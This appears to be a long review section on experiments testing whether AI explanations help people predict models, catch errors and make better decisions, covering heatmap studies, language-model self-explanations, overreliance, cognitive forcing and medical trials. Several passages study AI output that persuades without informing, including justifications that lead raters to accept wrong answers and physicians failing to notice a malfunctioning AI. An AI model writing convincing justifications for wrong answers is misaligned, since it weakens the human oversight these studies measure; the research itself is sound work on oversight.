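The researchers lowered fidelity by shifting the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one fidelity level, made 20 training predictions with feedback on the AI's classification, and then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

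| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average test accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 85% or 100%. It was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% than at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues considered a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 trials, large enough to matter, but they could neither establish a loss nor rule out one of that size.

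When the heatmaps' correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference. But at 70%, people's accuracy was already within five points of chance, so it had little room to fall. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce similar figures.

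The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the cases well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

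Some people who learned to predict the AI could not state its rule. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to associate shapes with classes without being able to put this into words. That is enough to predict the AI's output, but someone who has to record the grounds for a decision would write down the wrong ones.

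Even a correct heatmap did not help some people. Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting and nothing about the line, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for. Because every group received heatmaps, the experiment cannot show whether the less faithful ones misled people or just failed to help. It also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, on one simple rule.

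### Earlier studies with images

Before this experiment, researchers had looked for a link between fidelity and understanding by comparing existing attribution methods. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) recruited 1,150 people for forward simulation with images. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Most saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. A control group received heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas and did not depend on the model.

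| Accuracy in the last session | No heatmap | Control heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The husky model relied on backgrounds such as snow, and several kinds of heatmap made this easier to discover. None of the six methods reliably helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts. A highlighted ear doesn't help much when the two species have similar ears and the reader doesn't know whether the ear's shape or colour matters.

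The methods' scores on the deletion test of fidelity did not predict which heatmaps would help, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) likewise found correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between heatmap scores and people's accuracy. This study is weaker evidence about understanding, because participants judged whether the model's label was right and did not predict the model's output. The scores also measured how well a heatmap covered the object in the picture, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

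These designs could not isolate fidelity because the methods differ in other ways. One may produce a few smooth patches and another thousands of scattered dots. If the patches help people more despite a lower fidelity score, fidelity may be unimportant, or the dots may have been too cluttered for their higher fidelity to help. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Baer and colleagues add that the methods' fidelity scores often differed only slightly, and that people can compensate for a poor heatmap with what they already know about pictures. They used jagged lines, where that knowledge did not help, and varied fidelity by shifting the same heatmap, which kept its appearance constant.

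### Using a language model's account of itself

A reader might use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), such an explanation should be general, so that the reader can infer the model's answers to other inputs, and precise, so that those inferences match what the model does.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five language models, rather than people, then tried to predict that model's answer about a similar case, usually a real record that differed in at most two features.

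The cases had to be close because predicting a model's answer in a distant case requires information that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. A reader still can't predict how the model will compare the pea with a dollar bill without knowing what weight it would assign to the bill.

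Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that gave them. Mayne and colleagues also express this as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is a normalized gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

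To test whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answers. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, and it also fell for the other three families. These drops are evidence of some self-knowledge, but around nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings. Most of the benefit could therefore come from any sensible reason for the answer, so better prediction is only modest evidence that an explanation is faithful.

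In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated principle was to avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The form of the explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Reasoning traces raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while rationales written after the answer added only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution score added 10 to 17 points, and naming single words added almost nothing. When another language model rewrote the attributions as more fluent prose, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

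Much of the information in the traces was about the passage. For example, a trace might include the fact that the passage never mentions the office in question, which helps predict how any competent model will respond. Traces from Llama 3 raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

People seem to benefit much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. In the wider study, two language models making the same kind of predictions gained about 31 and 15 points on average. The models could apparently decline to predict, which would lower their starting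 accuracy and leave more to gain. On the volunteers' questions, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so results from language models may not carry over to people.

### Felt and demonstrated understanding

The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Their notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. But some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer, which may help explain the gap between confidence and accuracy.

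Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where predictions were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Of the 98 people in these two groups, 70 named a wrong rule, which can presumably feel as satisfying as finding the right one.

When the heatmaps were fully correct, five self-ratings, including understanding and helpfulness, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with test accuracy. The link came mainly from the good predictors. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among people who predicted at least 16 of 20 cases correctly, and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. These subgroups were small, and dividing people by their scores can itself weaken a correlation. But if the pattern holds, a high rating is informative mostly about people who have already shown that they understand.

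Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions of the model's outputs. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation works would learn more from asking people to predict a few outputs than from a satisfaction survey.

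### Predicting the model and judging its answers

The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment was always right, so participants who learned its rule learned the right rule. Real models can follow bad rules. In the husky task, for example, a participant could predict the model's output well by answering "wolf" for a husky in the snow. Anyone who can recognise a husky would then know when to overrule the model. But the participants who studied leaves never learned the true family of any leaf, so even someone who predicted every output would not know whether the model was right.

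In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, as users have to do. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With so few students, the difference is not evidence of harm, but there was no sign of benefit either. Language models given the same task improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with justifications, but they reached 85.0% without them when they could reason before judging. The justifications apparently replaced reasoning that the students were already doing themselves.

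## Experiments on decisions aided by predictive models

A dermatologist who can predict a model's output may still not know when to follow it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have people decide cases with known answers. They randomly assign each person to decide alone, with the model's prediction, or with both the prediction and an explanation.

People who see a prediction with an explanation often perform better than people who get no help, but the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain. The effect of the explanation is the difference in performance between people who saw the prediction with an explanation and people who saw the same prediction without one.

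In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had online workers tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes that other online workers had written. A model that gave each word a fixed weight classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. The researchers made a heatmap of each review by highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether a word counted toward genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

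| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Participants who saw the prediction and heatmap were right 21.4 percentage points more often than those with no help, but the heatmap added only 10.6 of those points. A statement of the model's accuracy added slightly more than the heatmap did. Participants who saw the heatmap without a prediction did only slightly better than guessing. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the training examples, because one of them was a fake review with many highlighted uses of "my", and at least one participant looked for the same pattern afterwards.

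### Pooled results

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies tested explanations by feature attribution, counterfactual or similar example. Each compared separate groups of people on decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. Haag reports standardised gains, meaning the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

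| Comparison | Standardised gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

A gain of 0.09 standard deviations is very small. When people answer 20 questions and get about 62% right, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 is about one more right decision in every hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain of 0.52 over no help is nearly six percentage points on the same test.

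An effect this small is also hard to detect. An experiment would need about 3,900 people, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.09. Experiments with 80 people per group will therefore often contradict one another by chance, and the ones that find a significant benefit will tend to overestimate it.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. A study is at greater risk of bias if, for example, its authors don't describe how they randomised participants, or if they exclude people after the experiment starts. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as low-risk, and in these the gain from explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07, also not significant. But the gain over no help was no smaller in the low-risk studies (0.62), so the added value of explanations in particular looks weaker in better research.

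The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences are small enough to be chance. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found that explanations had a small, non-significant effect compared with the prediction alone. All these figures concern accuracy. Explanations could still save time or help people learn, which Haag's analysis didn't cover.

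A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 effect sizes from over 100 experimental studies and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Haag's results are compatible with this, since people in the hotel experiment who had the prediction and heatmap beat people without help but fell well short of the model's 87%.

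People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. About half of the studies provided explanations, but Guo and colleagues note that these did not significantly improve decisions.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) examines the same question, using AI agents to find and screen experiments and extract their results with minimal human involvement, so the analysis can keep up with new research. As of October 2026, it estimated that people working with an AI performed 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) worse than the better of the two alone. The newer evidence therefore does not suggest that people have become better at combining their own judgement with an AI's.

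### Heatmaps of random words

In another condition of the hotel experiment, the prediction came with a heatmap that highlighted words at random. These heatmaps contained no information about the review or the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data to estimate the behavioral value of each explanation, which is the change in accuracy from adding it to the prediction.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
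|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random highlighting produced about two thirds of the ten-point gain from real highlighting. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from what the heatmap showed about the model. The remaining three-point difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

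The random heatmaps improved participants' scores by making them follow the model more often. Participants followed it on 73.4% of reviews with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones, and Lai and Tan found both rates significantly higher than when participants saw only the prediction. Since people could barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones and the model was right 87% of the time, following it more often was bound to improve their scores.

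Did the real heatmaps also help people recognise the model's errors? The published figures allow an estimate. A decision is right if the person follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. If r is the share of right predictions that people follow and w the share of wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.87 × r + 0.13 × (1 − w)

share of predictions followed = 0.87 × r + 0.13 × w

With real heatmaps, participants were 72.5% accurate and followed 78.7% of the model's predictions. This implies that they followed about 79% of right predictions (r) and 74% of wrong ones (w), so the likelihood ratio of their acceptance was only about 1.08. With random heatmaps, r was about 74% and w about 67%, so real heatmaps made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The figures for wrong predictions rest on only about 200 judgments per condition and could be off by several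 points, but they give no sign that real heatmaps helped people spot errors.

Other uninformative or misleading cues had similar effects. Lai and Tan found that participants followed the model more when told it was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip for a two-way choice, than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant 5 right answers out of 10. Apparently, many participants took any accuracy figure as a recommendation until the researchers explained what it meant.

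A simple formula shows when extra acceptance helps. Suppose that an explanation leads people to accept some predictions they would otherwise have rejected, and that the model is right in a share q of these cases. For decisions with two options,

change in accuracy = share of decisions that switch to acceptance × (2q − 1)

In the hotel experiment, people were close to guessing, so q was presumably near 0.87. If 10% of decisions switch, accuracy rises by 7.4 points, about as much as it did with random heatmaps. If q is 0.5, the gains and losses cancel out. If q is 0.3, switching 10% of decisions lowers accuracy by 4 points.

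This may be why explanations barely affected accuracy in another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people whether reviews of books or beer were positive, with help from a model that showed its confidence. Some explanations highlighted words that supported the model's favoured answer, some highlighted words for both answers, and some switched between these two formats. In one condition, experts wrote the explanations. None changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a task at which people and the model were about equally good. When two parties are equally accurate on a two-way choice, each is right in half of their disagreements, so accepting the model's answers indiscriminately does not improve accuracy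 on average. Guo and colleagues add that the explanations contained little useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect.

Any such experiment could easily include randomly generated explanations as a control. Without them, a gain in accuracy isn't enough to conclude that people used the content of an explanation, especially if the model is much better at the task than they are.

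### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. An explanation should therefore reduce this overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was the path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall. Participants first practised alone and with the AI. They learned whether they were right after each practice maze, but not during the test.

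The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the pay. The easiest mazes were 10 squares wide and the hardest 50. Some participants saw the path as a highlighted line on the maze, while others read it as a list of moves ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves.

| Maze | Explanation | Overreliance compared with the suggestion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Highlighted path | No clear difference |
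| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted path | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Highlighted path | Lower |
| All sizes | Written list of moves | No clear difference |
| Hard | Highlighted path that stops at the first wall it hits | Lower |
| Hard | Highlighted path that turns blue after going through a wall | None at all |

If the AI is right four times in five, someone who always checks and then finds the right exit is 20 percentage points more accurate than someone who accepts every suggestion. If each right answer pays a bonus b, checking earns an extra 0.2 × b on average, and a person who cares only about money and effort will check when that gain outweighs the effort. An explanation changes this choice only if it makes checking worth the effort when it otherwise wouldn't be. Checking was already worth the effort in an easy maze without an explanation, but apparently still wasn't in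 a hard maze with a list of moves.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as predicted. In a separate experiment with hard mazes, 114 people received 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. By the same arithmetic, checking was worth 0.2 cents per maze with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one.

In the last experiment, participants chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with both the suggestion and the path. The researchers varied the lower payment to find the point at which participants were indifferent between the two. Participants gave up more credits for explanations that made checking easier. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

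The perfect result for the path that turned blue comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. The explanations were also ideal, since a wrong answer always came with a visible error. Ordinary heatmaps have no equivalent of a wall, so a dermatologist who inspects one still has to make the diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their results extend to attributions such as SHAP, which don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is true.

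This account would explain why the average gain in the pooled results is so small, if most experiments use explanations that don't make checking much easier. It also fits the finding that the type of explanation made no clear difference, because how hard it is to check an output depends on the explanation and the task together. Haag reaches a similar view from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of information suits the mental work a task requires.

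Haag's 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions varied more than chance would produce, but most of the excess variation disappeared when Haag removed the five most unusual ones. The average barely changed, at 0.10. If the literature contained many experiments where answers were easy to check, there should be a sizeable group with large benefits. Either such experiments are rare, or ease of checking matters less outside mazes. Nobody can tell which from the pooled data, because Haag did not code the studies by how much effort it took to check an answer.

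The hotel experiment fits this account less well. The task was very hard, and the highlighted words gave people no practical way to check whether a review was fake, yet accuracy rose. The account is about overreliance, but here people improved by relying more on a model that was more accurate than they were. The random heatmap result also conflicts with one of the maze results, in which explanations that were hard to use did not make people more trusting. This may be because the maze participants had practised with feedback and seen the AI make mistakes, while the hotel participants had only three training reviews. Accuracy can rise because people check the model's answers better or because they accept more of them, and only better checking protects people when the model is wrong.

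### Experiments with doctors

Medicine is a harder test because doctors bring their own knowledge, and a wrong model can mislead them on cases they would otherwise get right. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased a diagnostic AI and asked hundreds of clinicians to use it to diagnose the causes of acute breathing problems in hospitalised patients. According to the summary in Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and explanations did not prevent this. In the formula above, q was low because the AI changed the clinicians' minds in many cases where it was wrong. Explanations could have protected the clinicians only by helping them recognise that the AI's reasons were bad.

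A more recent trial looks more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians examined 50 head scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

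When clinicians received correct, annotated AI advice, their odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who is right 75% of the time alone, this would mean an accuracy of about 85%. This substantial gain combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, because the comparison is with no AI at all. It also covers only the cases in which the AI was right, where a clinician who copied the advice would have had a perfect score.

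Yesil reports only one comparison with plain predictions, a rating of usefulness on which the annotated version scored slightly higher. This doesn't show whether the annotations improved diagnosis. The annotations also didn't clearly save time. Clinicians with correct, annotated advice were about 1.8 seconds faster per scan than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If they used some of the time to examine the annotated areas, they may have become more accurate rather than faster.

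The trial also measured underreliance, which is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. Underreliance did more damage overall than overreliance, and clinicians tended to do it when they were uncertain. The balance may depend on how accurate the AI in the experiment is, because one that is right in 80% of cases gives clinicians four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. With an AI this accurate, anything that persuades clinicians to accept more of its advice is likely to improve their average performance. As with the hotel reviews, a control condition with random annotations would show how much of the benefit depends on the annotations' content.

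*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a trial in which physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) summarises the results for the 48 physicians in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Their accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the final stage, when every answer from the AI was wrong and they could be right only by rejecting it. Only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

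This trial did not test explanations, because its two groups differed only in when they saw the AI's answer. The researchers suggest that explanations or indicators of uncertainty might help physicians notice malfunctions, but this still needs to be tested. The earlier trial gives some reason for doubt, since explanations did not keep the biased AI from misleading clinicians. The heart-sound trial was also a laboratory exercise on one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems would fail so abruptly.

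Of the three medical experiments, the ones on breathing problems and brain scans included explanations. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues also did, and it directly compared advice with and without explanations. But the same doctors worked under both conditions, and Haag excluded such studies because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

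If people don't check advice because checking takes effort, a designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. A system may hide the AI's answer until the user has recorded their own, or make the user wait for an explanation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several cognitive forcing measures in a task about food, where the AI's explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised in a photograph. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong predictions with cognitive forcing than with simple explanations, but they also accepted fewer right ones.

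This side effect can outweigh the benefit. In an invented example with decisions between two options, a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Cognitive forcing lowers acceptance of its wrong answers from 60% to 45%, and of its right answers from 90% to 85%. People then correct 30 more of the model's errors (15% of 200) but reject 40 more of its right answers (5% of 800), so they make 10 more mistakes overall. Mistakes increase because forcing lowers acceptance of wrong answers only three times as much as acceptance of right ones, while the model gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Forcing would be worthwhile with a less accurate model, or where wrongly accepting an answer does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

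In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. The AI was always wrong in the final stage, so an independent judgement should have helped most there, but these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 participants, the 13-point gap may be partly chance.

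The cost-of-checking account suggests why. Cognitive forcing makes people think, but it doesn't make the right answer easier to recognise. A physician whose classification differs from the AI's knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one, whereas someone who sees a path go through a wall knows that the path is wrong. Forcing should therefore work best when people are good at the task but inattentive, and worst when they are unsure of their own judgement, though the trial did not test this directly.

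The researchers who ran the trial suggest that regularly having doctors make an independent diagnosis first could also keep their skills from fading, although each diagnosis takes longer. Users may resist, however. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose a design based on staff preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

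## Experiments on reasons and sources given by language models

The predictive models in most of these experiments could only mark parts of an input or show similar cases. A language model can also write an argument for its answer and link to supporting documents. Both might make errors easier to spot. But a model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, and links can reassure readers who never open them.

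### Arguments that readers cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to study how written reasons affect people who have little other basis for judgment. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an argument, but not enough to solve most of the problems.

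Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces. The fourth group saw one-sided rationales from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which was told to explain why each answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth group saw arguments for and against each answer, also from DeepSeek-V3.

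The researchers report precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted and the likelihood ratio of a verdict of "correct":

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

likelihood ratio = precision / (1 − precision)

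When people saw only the answer, their precision was 53.3% and their recall was 60.9%. They therefore accepted 53.4% of wrong answers (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533), and the likelihood ratio of their acceptance was 1.14 (0.533 / 0.467).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.4% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 1.24 |
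| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58.5% | 1.28 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 1.38 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.45 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces and people who saw arguments for and against the answer were each right in 60.4% of their judgments, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast.

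The clearest difference between traces and two-sided arguments is that people accepted more answers with traces, about 8 percentage points more of the right ones and 8 points more of the wrong ones. These effects cancel out when half the answers are right. If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 70% of cases correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided arguments. As with cognitive forcing, two-sided arguments would be the better choice if the model were less accurate or its errors did more harm.

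All these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 200 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain from two-sided arguments would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. The warning that one-sided rationales create false trust is based on about five extra acceptances per hundred wrong answers, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that nothing helped much. At the highest ratio in the table, 1.45, a person's acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 59%.

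One published example suggests why the arguments against an answer had limited value. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't solve the integral can't tell whether the model made any of them.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet DeepSeek-V3 wrote those rationales from only the question and the answer, so they could at best be guesses about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer.

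People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the rest. The published figures imply that about 55% of the first set of answers were right and 44% of the second. A helpful-seeming trace was thus a slight sign of a right answer, but people's verdicts varied as if it were a strong one. (They gave the rating after the verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

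### A score for how well justifications expose errors

Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without detecting a single error. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a balanced verifiability score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy to judge without help and those that are hard.

1. A rater sees a question and a model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
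2. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly.
3. A rater judges the same answers with the model's justification.
4. The score is the average of the four cells' shares of correct judgments in step 3.

The figures for two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how the score works.

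| Correct judgments with the justification | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, judged correctly without it | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Right answer, misjudged without it | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| Wrong answer, judged correctly without it | 0.723 | 0.263 |
| Wrong answer, misjudged without it | 0.469 | 0.073 |
| Balanced verifiability score | 0.760 | 0.569 |
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 75.4% | 95.9% |

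A rater who accepts everything gets 1 in the first two cells and 0 in the other two, for a score of 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 scores barely above 0.5. Raters who had correctly rejected its wrong answers mostly accepted them after reading the justifications.

The same pattern appeared across seven models and five benchmarks. The more accurate models often had lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters caught fewer of their errors. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest verifiability score of any model, 0.833.

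This finding doesn't necessarily mean that better models write more deceptive justifications. A strong model's few mistakes tend to be on difficult or ambiguous questions, where errors are harder to spot even when the justification is honest. DeepSeek-V3 also got only about 4% of the GSM8K questions wrong, or roughly 8 of the 200 that the researchers sampled. These determine half of its score, so a few errors in the answer key could change it considerably.

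The raters were three language models, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. The researchers let them reason before judging the bare answer but not before judging the answer with its justification, since this combination came closest to the verdicts of the 19 students in their human study. It also makes justifications look worse, because the raters could reason only when they had no justification. When language models could reason before both judgments, they improved on the students' questions from 85.0% without justifications to 90.8% with them.

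The students' own accuracy was slightly lower with justifications (80.9%) than without (83.6%). Together they judged 40 competition problems, ten from each cell, without paper or a calculator. Each student made eight judgments with justifications and eight without, for a total of 152 of each. If these judgments were independent, the effect of the justifications could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. Justifications therefore seem unlikely to help people much if they can already solve such problems.

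Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They conclude that this training doesn't consistently improve verifiability, but the finished model scored higher than the raw one in all eight comparisons in their detailed tables. A later stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer the kind of response that people rate highly, made raters better at recognising right answers they had misjudged without the justification, but worse at rejecting wrong answers they had judged correctly without it. Both changes occurred in all eight comparisons, as we would expect if the training made justifications more convincing whether or not the answers were right. But the models also made fewer errors after this stage, so the remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

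Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in simpler language, or in a more professional style did not reliably raise the score. Adding expressions of doubt to the responses with the lowest model confidence did not reliably raise it either, because models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

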